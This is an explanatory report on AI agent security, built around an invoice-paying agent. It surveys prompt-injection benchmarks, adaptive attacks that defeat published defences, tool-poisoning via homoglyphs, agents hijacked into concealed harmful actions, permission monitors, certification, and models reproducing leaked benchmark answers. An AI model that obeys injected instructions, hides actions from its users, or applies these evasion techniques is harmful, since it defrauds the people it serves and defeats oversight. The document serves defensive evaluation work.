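On business tasks, Astra is slightly less accurate than Sol but more than twice as likely to succeed on all 20 runs. This is strong evidence that consistency can improve without a rise in average success. Other work supports this conclusion. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports that Astra solved 34.5% of its game-development tasks in all three attempts, compared with 3.4% for Sol. In *CausalDS*, Astra's pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k attempts) stay close together over ten attempts, while those of two open-weight models diverge.

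In the audits, by contrast, the newer of Astra and Sol is less consistent. The two models have the same average success there, so average success doesn't explain the difference. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) also finds that consistency varies widely within a single benchmark. On one group of tasks, Astra's pass^k equals its pass@k over three attempts, which means it solved each task either every time or never. On another group, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task.

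The choice of measure also affects whether the gap appears to have narrowed. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the ratio on software incidents nearly doubles, from 0.26 to 0.49, which suggests a narrower gap. But the difference between average success and success on all five runs barely changes, from 26 to 27 percentage points.

The claim that reliability lags behind capability therefore seems too general for the models of late 2026. Some have become much more consistent on some kinds of work, but a gain in one field doesn't reliably predict a gain in another. Audits probably resemble invoice checking more closely than game development does, and results on audits are mixed. The benchmark percentages don't apply directly to the wholesaler's invoices, because benchmark designers choose difficult tasks and most invoices are routine.

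Greater consistency won't help if the agent relies on an outdated record, because it will pay the old account every time. Kraishan's six models include Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, all older than Astra or Opus 5.5. The wholesaler would have to test whether the newest models are better at detecting a plausible but wrong value, for example by giving its agent outdated supplier records in a copy of the payment system that can't move real money.

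## Hostile instructions in tool results

The agent can make mistakes because a record is outdated, but also because someone sent an e-mail designed to mislead it. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model reads, to change what the model does. In direct injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect injection, a third party plants them in material that the agent fetches for an honest user, such as an invoice or a web page. The wholesaler worries mainly about indirect injection because anyone can send it e-mail.

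### One input for data and instructions

Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. For example, a program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has only one input, a sequence of tokens in which the agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and all the tool results. The network computes the next token from the whole sequence. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes this as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system mixes trusted instructions with untrusted data.

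The software can mark where a supplier's e-mail begins and ends, and developers can train a model to ignore instructions between the marks. This makes the model less likely to obey them, but nothing in the network prevents it from doing so.

Perfect marking wouldn't solve the problem either. A genuine invoice contains a request to pay a sum to an account by a certain date. The agent has to act on part of that request and check the rest, so it can't ignore every request in an e-mail.

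### AgentDojo's three measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of indirect injection. It simulates an office suite, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are what the attacker wants done, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases across the four settings. The attack text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an e-mail.

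After each run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes to determine whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
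- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Suppose the wholesaler pairs each of 40 invoices with each of 5 attacker goals, which gives 200 attacked cases. Without an attack, the agent handles 36 of the 40 invoices correctly, so its benign utility is 90%. Under attack, it handles the invoice correctly in 150 cases (75%) and does what the attacker wants in 10 (5%). In the other 40, it mishandles the invoice but doesn't carry out the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the wholesaler's payments would count those 40 as successes.

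A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent couldn't do what the attacker wanted. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure under attack is weak evidence that it resisted the attacker's instructions.

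InjecAgent, a slightly earlier and simpler benchmark, gives the model a single prepared tool result containing the attack, then scores the response. This is quicker to run, but it doesn't test whether the agent would have chosen that tool or could still finish the user's work.

### Stronger attacks and repeated attempts

CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to the benchmark's attacks. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, although the team hadn't designed them for those.

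CAISI then looked at five attacker goals, from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files for ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every case had an independent 57% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would succeed almost every time, so attacks must have almost always failed in some cases. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because the average gives a harmless e-mail the same weight as a mass theft of data.

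Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in their October 2025 study of 12 published defences, ten of which target prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results and tells the model to ignore instructions in them | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the tool result | Above 95% |
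| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors that flag hostile text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

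AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues warn that the last column can't be used to rank the defences, because they mostly kept each defence's original test. An attack on StruQ counted as a success if it made the model print a fixed phrase, while an attack on MetaSecAlign had to make an agent take a harmful action.

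In tests by Nasr and colleagues on a subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant would beat the search. The researchers still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

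### What a defence costs

A defence can also stop the agent from doing its job, so it needs a utility figure alongside its attack success rate. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both for ten defences. In its adaptive test, a language model rewrites the injection over six rounds. The model is given only the number of cases in which each version succeeded, not which defence is running. Nasr and colleagues used much stronger attackers, which could use a detector's confidence scores.

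Tests that use only fixed attacks can be misleading. PIGuard, used as a filter that deletes suspicious sentences from tool results, cut the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro to zero, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more than the fixed attacks did with no filter. The filter also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

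Results for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash allow a comparison between defences:

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Reminder before each tool result | 89.5% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| DataFilter | 91.2% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| PIGuard | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Progent | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | 59.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
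| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The adaptive attack scores lower than the fixed one in some rows because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better.

On this model, a one-sentence reminder not to follow instructions in tool results protected better against the adaptive attack than PIGuard did, and it did not reduce utility. A tester who looked only at fixed attacks would choose PIGuard. The ranking was reversed on GPT-4o-mini, where the adaptive attack succeeded in 40.4% of cases with the reminder and 28.0% with PIGuard. The last three defences restrict what the agent may do rather than looking for hostile text, and the next section explains how such designs work.

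Restrictions help least when the attacker wants the agent to misuse a tool it needs anyway. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one early defence on GPT-4o. The model chose its tools before reading any outside text, and attack success fell to 7.5%. But in 17% of their cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The same is true of every payment the invoice agent makes, because it needs the transfer tool.

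An attack's success also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside content. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks on this basis. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, 31% when the user named the action but left details such as the payee to a document (as in "Pay this invoice"), and 54% when the document determined the action, though this last figure rests on only 24 cases. In one of their bank cases, the altered bill contained no sentence that looked like an instruction, so the filter let it through and the agent paid the attacker. An accountant would see this as a forged invoice and catch it by comparing the account number with the supplier's record.

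### Results on recent models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know.

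Participants succeeded at least once against every model. Their attacks worked 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. When the researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35.1%. An auditor who wants to know how many kinds of task an attacker can subvert needs this last figure, although it would probably have risen with more attempts.

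Capability predicted robustness poorly across the 13 models, as CAISI also stresses in its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better, the opposite of the 2024 pattern in AgentDojo.

Newer models do much better against those recorded attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which attacks transferred from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That test replayed old attacks and did not search for new ones. Most of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues published had worked on weaker models, and such attacks rarely work on strong ones. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3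 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5, whereas the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore ran a new search. Sixteen agents worked on each of 100 scenarios, shared notes, and had up to 320 attempts between them. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they succeeded. The Gemini models ran without Google's outside safeguards.

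| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

In these scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model carry out a tool call that was unrelated to the user's request but usually harmless, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while booking a lesson. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. The attack success rates may therefore be higher than they would be for goals like theft, which a model also has reason to refuse because they are harmful.

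### Why published rates are hard to compare

In the same study, with GLM-5.3 as the attacker and Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target, the search succeeded in about 89% of the new scenarios. A variant of the search, with the same two models in the same roles, succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%). The first test allowed 150 attempts, used mostly harmless goals and switched off the outside safeguards. The second allowed 25 attempts, used malicious goals and left the safeguards on. The two figures don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

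Even within one dataset, the rate depends on what the tester counts. Participants in the competition could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The rate also depends on whether an attack must be concealed to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of those failed the test for concealment, which leaves 8.5%. The wholesaler would lose its money whether or not the attack was concealed, so 16% is the better figure for its purposes.

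An attacker's knowledge can raise or lower the success rate. In AgentDojo, an attack that addressed GPT-4o by another model's name succeeded 23.7% of the time, versus 45.8% for one that used no name. Knowing how MELON works raised attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%. But when Ma and colleagues gave their automated attacker PIGuard's internal scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, apparently because it focused on passing the filter and wrote less persuasive text.

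The mix of tasks can affect attack success rates more than any of this. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in AgentDojo's chat setting, but they never achieved one travel goal that required two unrelated actions.

A usable report therefore has to state:

- the version of the model and agent, and which filters, permissions and outside safeguards were active;
- who or what carried out the attacks, what the attacker knew, and what feedback it received;
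- how many attempts it had per case, and whether the rate counts attempts or cases;
- what counted as success and how the tester checked it;
- the user tasks and attacker goals, with a separate result for each goal;
- the share of user tasks completed with and without an attack.

The following example report on the invoice agent uses invented numbers. Version 3, with the bank's own checks switched off, sent money to an unlisted account in 4 of 200 cases. The attacker was an automated search that had access to the agent's instructions and every tool call, with 150 attempts per case. The tester read the result from the bank's log. The agent handled 96% of invoices correctly without an attack and 91% under attack.

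### What falling rates can show

Some of the recent fall in attack success rates is real progress. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same collection of attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model must have been harder to hijack with those attacks. Stronger attackers have not cancelled out the gain so far. When each Gemini model attacked itself in the test by Kurakin and colleagues, the success rate within 150 attempts was 83% for 3.6 Flash and 13% for 4 Argon. A model that withstands more attempts by better attackers raises the cost of fraud and will deter some people from trying it.

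But Argon's rate rose from 0% to 13% to 34% when only the attacker and the number of attempts changed. The rate measures how a particular attacker did against a particular defender, so it can't show that no successful attack exists. In the competition, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so the results didn't suggest that attackers were running out of ideas.

A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection if the fraudster can practise elsewhere. They can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the invoice agent, try thousands of e-mails on it and send the wholesaler only one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. That one e-mail's chance of success could therefore be closer to 50% than to 0.5%, and limiting the number of messages per sender would hardly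 help.

The wholesaler can use these rates to choose between models if the same attacker tested both with the same budget. For the rule about bank accounts, it should assume that someone will find an e-mail that gets past the model, and have separate software check the account before any money leaves.

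## Certificates for systems that call tools

Software that checks the account number before each transfer is short and deterministic, so an engineer can prove what it does. Nobody can yet do this for the language model that requests the transfer. A certificate for the invoice agent could therefore cover very different things:

- how often the agent behaves correctly on inputs from a declared distribution, at a stated confidence;
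- whether a single decision, such as one payment, would still be right if the tool result behind it were slightly wrong;
- what the software around the model refuses to do, whatever the model writes.

A vendor could call any of these "certified", but a wholesaler worried about fraud would benefit most from a guarantee about the surrounding software, because that guarantee doesn't depend on how the model responds to an e-mail.

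### Tool choice under a declared distribution

LLMCert-T, a method by Yeon and colleagues, certifies one step of an agent's work, the choice of a tool. Some agents use large public collections to which anyone can add tools. The descriptions are too long for the model to read them all, so a search program called a retriever first picks the tools whose descriptions are closest to the user's request. In the experiments, the retriever cuts 300 tools to 10, and the model chooses one. The model sees a tool's name, description and arguments but not its code, so a dishonest publisher can use a misleading description to get a tool chosen.

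The test needs a specification that defines a correct choice. One specification requires the chosen tool to do what the user asked, even when there are attractive substitutes. Another also requires a suitable tool to stay among the ten, even when near-copies crowd the list. The other three forbid choosing a tool with more privileges than the user has, refusing when a suitable tool is available, and drifting to a related task.

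The attacker is a generator that uses a language model to write descriptions of new tools. For some specifications, it also copies another tool's arguments, swaps letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, or adds labels such as "v2" and "[official]". After each round, it receives the agent's choice of tool and writes new descriptions. A run succeeds if the agent chooses correctly in all ten rounds, and it ends in failure at the first wrong choice. Each run counts as one trial because each round depends on the one before.

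Yeon and colleagues made 1,000 runs per specification and calculated a Clopper-Pearson bound from the pooled results. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B choosing among tools, with Gemma-3 4B as the generator's model. Without inserted tools, accuracy was about 77%.

| What the inserted tools try to do | Runs with only correct choices | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Look more suitable than the right tool | 18% | 20% |
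| Crowd out the right tool with near-copies | 18% | 20% |
| Get the agent to accept excessive privileges | 63% | 65% |
| Make the agent refuse | 70% | 73% |
| Divert the agent to a related task | 72% | 75% |

With 95% confidence, this agent succeeds in at most 20% of runs when the generator supplies attractive substitutes. A stronger attacker could only lower that rate, so the 20% bound also holds in the worst case and is enough to reject the agent.

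To approve an agent, an auditor needs a lower bound on how often it behaves correctly. An upper bound cannot justify approval, however high it is. For example, an agent that fails its only trial still has a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on its success rate, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time fails one trial in twenty.

An earlier version of the paper, which called the method ToolCert, reported lower bounds and described them as guarantees of worst-case performance. They were close to zero for the two most damaging attacks. But a low lower bound doesn't prove that an agent is bad, because a good agent also gets one if the test is small. Even a high lower bound would have held only against this generator, so it wouldn't have guaranteed worst-case performance. With 1,000 runs the two bounds are close (180 successes give a lower bound of 16% and an upper bound of 20%), but only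 the upper bound also holds against stronger attackers.

The bound also depends on a language model that judges whether each chosen tool was suitable. If the judge's reply is unreadable after several attempts, the run counts as a failure. This affects fewer than 0.4% of runs, but it makes an upper bound slightly too low.

The wholesaler can avoid these attacks because its agent has four fixed tools and outsiders cannot add more. It could still use the same procedure to test payments, treating each complete invoice as one trial.

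### One decision over a neighbourhood of tool results

The supplier's record may be out of date or labelled with the wrong source and still look normal. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) therefore uses a gate that allows an action only if it would be safe for every record that the received one might plausibly stand for. The gate reads the structured fields and the proposed action but none of the free text, so instructions hidden in an e-mail can't influence it directly.

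In the paper's example, an agent is about to approve a transaction. The record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check. The policy allows scores up to 0.60 from a credit check, but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screening. The source label may be out of date, and the score may have come from a sanctions screening. The true score may also differ from the recorded one by up to 0.10.

| What may be wrong | Worst case | Result |
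|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 against a limit of 0.60 | Safe |
| The score | 0.56 against 0.60 | Safe |
| The source | 0.46 against 0.52 | Safe |
| The score and the source | 0.56 against 0.52 | Unsafe |

A system that checked the score and the source separately would approve the transaction. CAGE lists the possible sources, tests the full range of scores under each, and sends the case to a person.

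Delattre and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever certificates cover the two kinds of error separately. Write *s* for the source and *x* for the score, and let *s*′ and *x*′ range over their plausible values. There are safety rules and records for which

$$\big[\forall x'\ \mathrm{Safe}(s,x')\big]\ \text{and}\ \big[\forall s'\ \mathrm{Safe}(s',x)\big]\quad\text{hold, but}\quad \forall s',x'\ \mathrm{Safe}(s',x')\quad\text{does not.}$$

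In the example, every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 falls into this gap. The gap is 0.08 wide, which is the difference between the two limits or the permitted drift, whichever is smaller. Robustness tests can leave a similar gap. If the invoice agent has one certificate for reworded invoices and another for outdated records, neither covers a reworded invoice from a supplier whose record is outdated.

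CAGE's guarantee depends on how the policy is specified. If the policy is a program with simple numerical limits, the certificate applies to the policy itself. If nobody can write the policy down, CAGE trains a network to imitate it from examples and certifies the network, in one version by randomised smoothing. But the network may have learned the wrong rule. In one run on card transactions, 8.2% of the approvals that a learned version certified were unsafe under the actual policy.

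Any gate that provides this guarantee must refuse actions close to a limit. On an ordinary mix of card transactions, the exact version cleared 57% automatically and left the rest to people. The guarantee also assumes that every action passes through the gate, that the software that validates records works, and that errors stay within the declared range. The last assumption failed quickly in one dataset, where scores for the same card could drift by more than 0.10 after about ten seconds. When Delattre and colleagues permitted older records, the rate of wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, although the certificate stayed correct for errors within the range.

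The certificate covers only one decision, so it doesn't extend to a sequence of payments or to prompt injection in general. Delattre and colleagues haven't measured how often the gap occurs in deployed agents. The wholesaler could adapt the idea to the rule about bank accounts by including recent versions of the supplier's record in the neighbourhood. The agent would then pay only accounts that appear in all of them, and a clerk would handle any supplier who had just changed banks.

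### Permission rules outside the model

In computer security, a reference monitor is software that checks every action before it takes effect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists three classic requirements for one: no action may bypass it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. If a monitor meets all three, its rules hold for every possible output of the model.

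*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts such a monitor between an agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the arguments. The monitor checks the rules that forbid calls first, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. The wholesaler could allow a transfer only if the account is on a list of approved accounts and the amount is at most €5,000. Any other call returns an error message to the model.

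Assistants with more varied work need a different policy for each task. In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. An SMT solver checks whether a proposed policy *P*′ satisfies

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P).$$

A new policy takes effect automatically if it is at least as strict as the old one. Otherwise it needs approval. A hijacked model therefore can't give itself new permissions without approval from a person or a rule. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

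Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0%. However, the main test automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. This removed the protection of monotonic confinement, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The wholesaler needs that ability less because its rules are the same for every invoice. It can use what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which people write once and task-specific policies cannot override.

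A perfectly enforced rule may still be the wrong one. Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of one call at a time, so an agent could split a €9,000 invoice into two payments of €4,500 without breaking the limit. It could also pay the same invoice twice, because each call would be acceptable on its own. A policy update could withdraw the permission after the first payment, but a language model would have to propose it. A monitor that keeps its own list of paid invoices would be safer.

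*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete, and that people easily get policies wrong. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions required for the task, such as steering an agent towards one of several acceptable products, and attacks on what the agent writes to the user.

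A clerk might approve a payment above €5,000, and the agent might then send a different one. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to the exact request. The agent proposes an action, a policy engine approves it with all its details, and a separate program carries it out only if every detail still matches. In the paper's version of the invoice example, changing the recipient after approval makes the request invalid. The design can't help if the policy approves the wrong recipient.

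### Tracking where data came from

A list of approved accounts works when someone knows the right values in advance. For other values, the monitor must check where they came from. Systems with information-flow control label data by origin and block data from an untrusted source from reaching a sensitive action.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines these labels with what Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describes as the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the data but can't call tools. An invoice might go through such a system as follows:

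1. From the clerk's instruction alone, the privileged model writes a short program that reads the e-mail, finds the order, looks up the supplier and makes the transfer.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When it needs the order number, the quarantined model extracts it from the e-mail.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and keeps track of the labels as the program combines values.
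4. Before the transfer, the interpreter checks that the account number came from the supplier's record and the amount from the open order.

A hostile e-mail can change the order number that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the program. The fraudster could still give the number of another genuine order, and the wholesaler might then pay a real supplier too early. A stricter system would block this payment because the e-mail determined which order the program looked up, but it would also block every legitimate payment.

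The strict property, noninterference, would mean that nothing an outsider writes can change what the agent does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) argues that this is too strict for useful agents. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if the imaginary agent has all the same leaks. This separates the effects of prompt injection from faults in the plan, but it lets a bad plan pass. For example, both agents would follow a plan to pay whatever account the invoice shows.

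Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that a simple "fence" provides relative security on finite runs. The fence permanently revokes every tool that an injection could use when the system first reads untrusted data. The proof assumes that each injection is a single call and that the times at which the model obeys injections are fixed in advance. The invoice agent would lose its transfer tool as soon as it opened an e-mail, so a separate program or a person would have to make the payment.

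Designs like CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. Suppose a program stops with an error only if a secret number is even. An outsider who sees whether the next e-mail arrives learns something about the number, even though the program never sent it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated one leak through errors and another through indirect dependencies. Garby adds that information-flow systems often deliberately relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely.

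### The cost in completed tasks

Estimates of how many ordinary tasks these designs stop an agent from completing vary widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Ma and Schmid tested their own SecureClaw with GPT-4o-mini, and it completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.1% without a defence. In AutoDojo, the adaptive test in the previous section, CaMeL completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent.

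Planning before reading is hard when the next step depends on what the agent finds, so the choice of model probably explains part of the difference between CaMeL's two results. The wholesaler's work is repetitive enough that its engineers could write the program themselves and use a model only to extract the order number. The agent would lose little of the flexibility it needs, and the engineers could test the program like any other software.

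Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL and FIDES, a similar design, to such agents. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, while the FIDES version added 29.6 times as many because it calls the planner again at every step. An additional check also had trouble telling fake cookie banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary work. Dismissing banners is a normal part of using the web, so a plan that allows it can't rule out a harmful click on a fake one.

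### Attacks designed for these defences

Most of the attack success rates above come from fixed attacks, and such attacks had made many model-based defences look far better than they were. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent. They disguised the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, so that the model writing the policy would permit it. Both that model and the agent's were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

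| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Chat service | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one on average, probably because the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. The office results don't show whether Progent helps, since the undefended agent ignored those injections too. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

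This is weak evidence that Progent withstands determined attackers. Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written template and only eight user tasks per setting, and their company builds security tools on the same principle. Other results point the same way. *AgentSys* (2026) isolates untrusted text and passes on only structured values, and an automated attack by its developers raised the attack success rate from 0.78% to 2.06%. AutoDojo's adaptive attack also rarely succeeded against Progent or CaMeL on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All of these tests involved far less effort than the attacks that broke the 12 defences studied by Nasr and colleagues.

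If the monitor works, every successful attack on Progent used a call that the policy allowed at that moment. An attacker therefore does best to get the policy widened or to do harm with existing permissions. Repeated attempts can't make the monitor accept a forbidden transfer, but they steadily raise the attacker's chance of success against a model that only tends to refuse.

### Guaranteed safe AI

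A monitor can prove that the account is on the supplier's record, but not that the record is right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from the software to its effects on the world. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check.

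The best argument for this approach starts from the limits of testing. Nobody can run enough trials to show that a catastrophe happens less than once in a billion hours, and an attacker won't draw inputs from the distribution used in testing. Engineers already calculate whether a bridge will stand instead of building thousands to test. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could let a powerful AI system they don't trust write the plan and the proof, and rely on a small program to check the proof. A more capable AI could find harder proofs without anyone having to trust it more.

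The wholesaler could do a modest version of this. Its world model would describe account balances, open orders, supplier records and the bank's transfer function, and would allow an e-mail to contain any text. The proof would show that no sequence of tool calls can send money to an account missing from the record, whatever a fraudster writes in an e-mail.

Critics object that no adequate model exists for most of what people fear from AI. The wholesaler's model leaves out the employee who changes a supplier's bank details after a convincing phone call. Including her would require predicting how people respond to lies, and a model of an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts would have to cover far more. The proof would be valid even if the model described the world badly. Jia and Rinard found exploitable errors when a verifier's assumptions about a computer were wrong only about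 how it rounded numbers, and a model of a society would be much less accurate. If an AI also wrote the model, people would have to find mistakes in a description too large for them to read.

A model can be cautious where it can't be accurate, as the wholesaler's model is in allowing any e-mail. But if a model allows too many outcomes, hardly any action can be proved safe. CAGE had to refer 43% of card transactions to people even though it allowed for only small errors in a few fields. With a similarly cautious model for an agent that talks to the public, saying nothing might be the only action that could be proved safe.

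Supporters can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a safe fallback when the two differ. This is a good answer if the monitor detects the mismatch in time and a safe fallback is available. The wholesaler can hold payments for a day at little cost, but it may not be able to recover a transfer it has already sent. Similarly, an AI can't withdraw dangerous instructions it has already published.

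A proof about a system that calls tools matters only if its model of the world is accurate enough. The strongest defense of such proofs is that testing relies on a model too. An auditor who samples last year's invoices, for example, assumes that next year's will be similar. A written model at least lets others challenge such assumptions, which is a good reason to write one, but writing it down doesn't make it accurate. Engineers can probably write an accurate enough model for transfers through a single bank interface, but nobody has yet shown how to write one for an agent whose effects depend on how people react to what it says.

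## Why behaviour under test can differ from behaviour in use

Even if next year's invoices resemble last year's, a test's failure rate predicts the failure rate in use only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it would at work, the scoring measures the right thing, and the system doesn't change afterwards. Each of these conditions has recently failed in tests of leading models.

### Leaked test data

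A model that saw a test's questions and answers during training can score well without being able to do similar work elsewhere. SWE-bench Verified, for two years a standard measure of programming skill, consists of 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. The projects' original repairs are on the web, where model developers collect training data.

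*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI detected the leak. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter that the bug report doesn't mention, but the model's written reasoning described it as part of a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5, which had the answers, question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and where the evidence of a leak looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the details itself. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem in some cases, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID number to do so.

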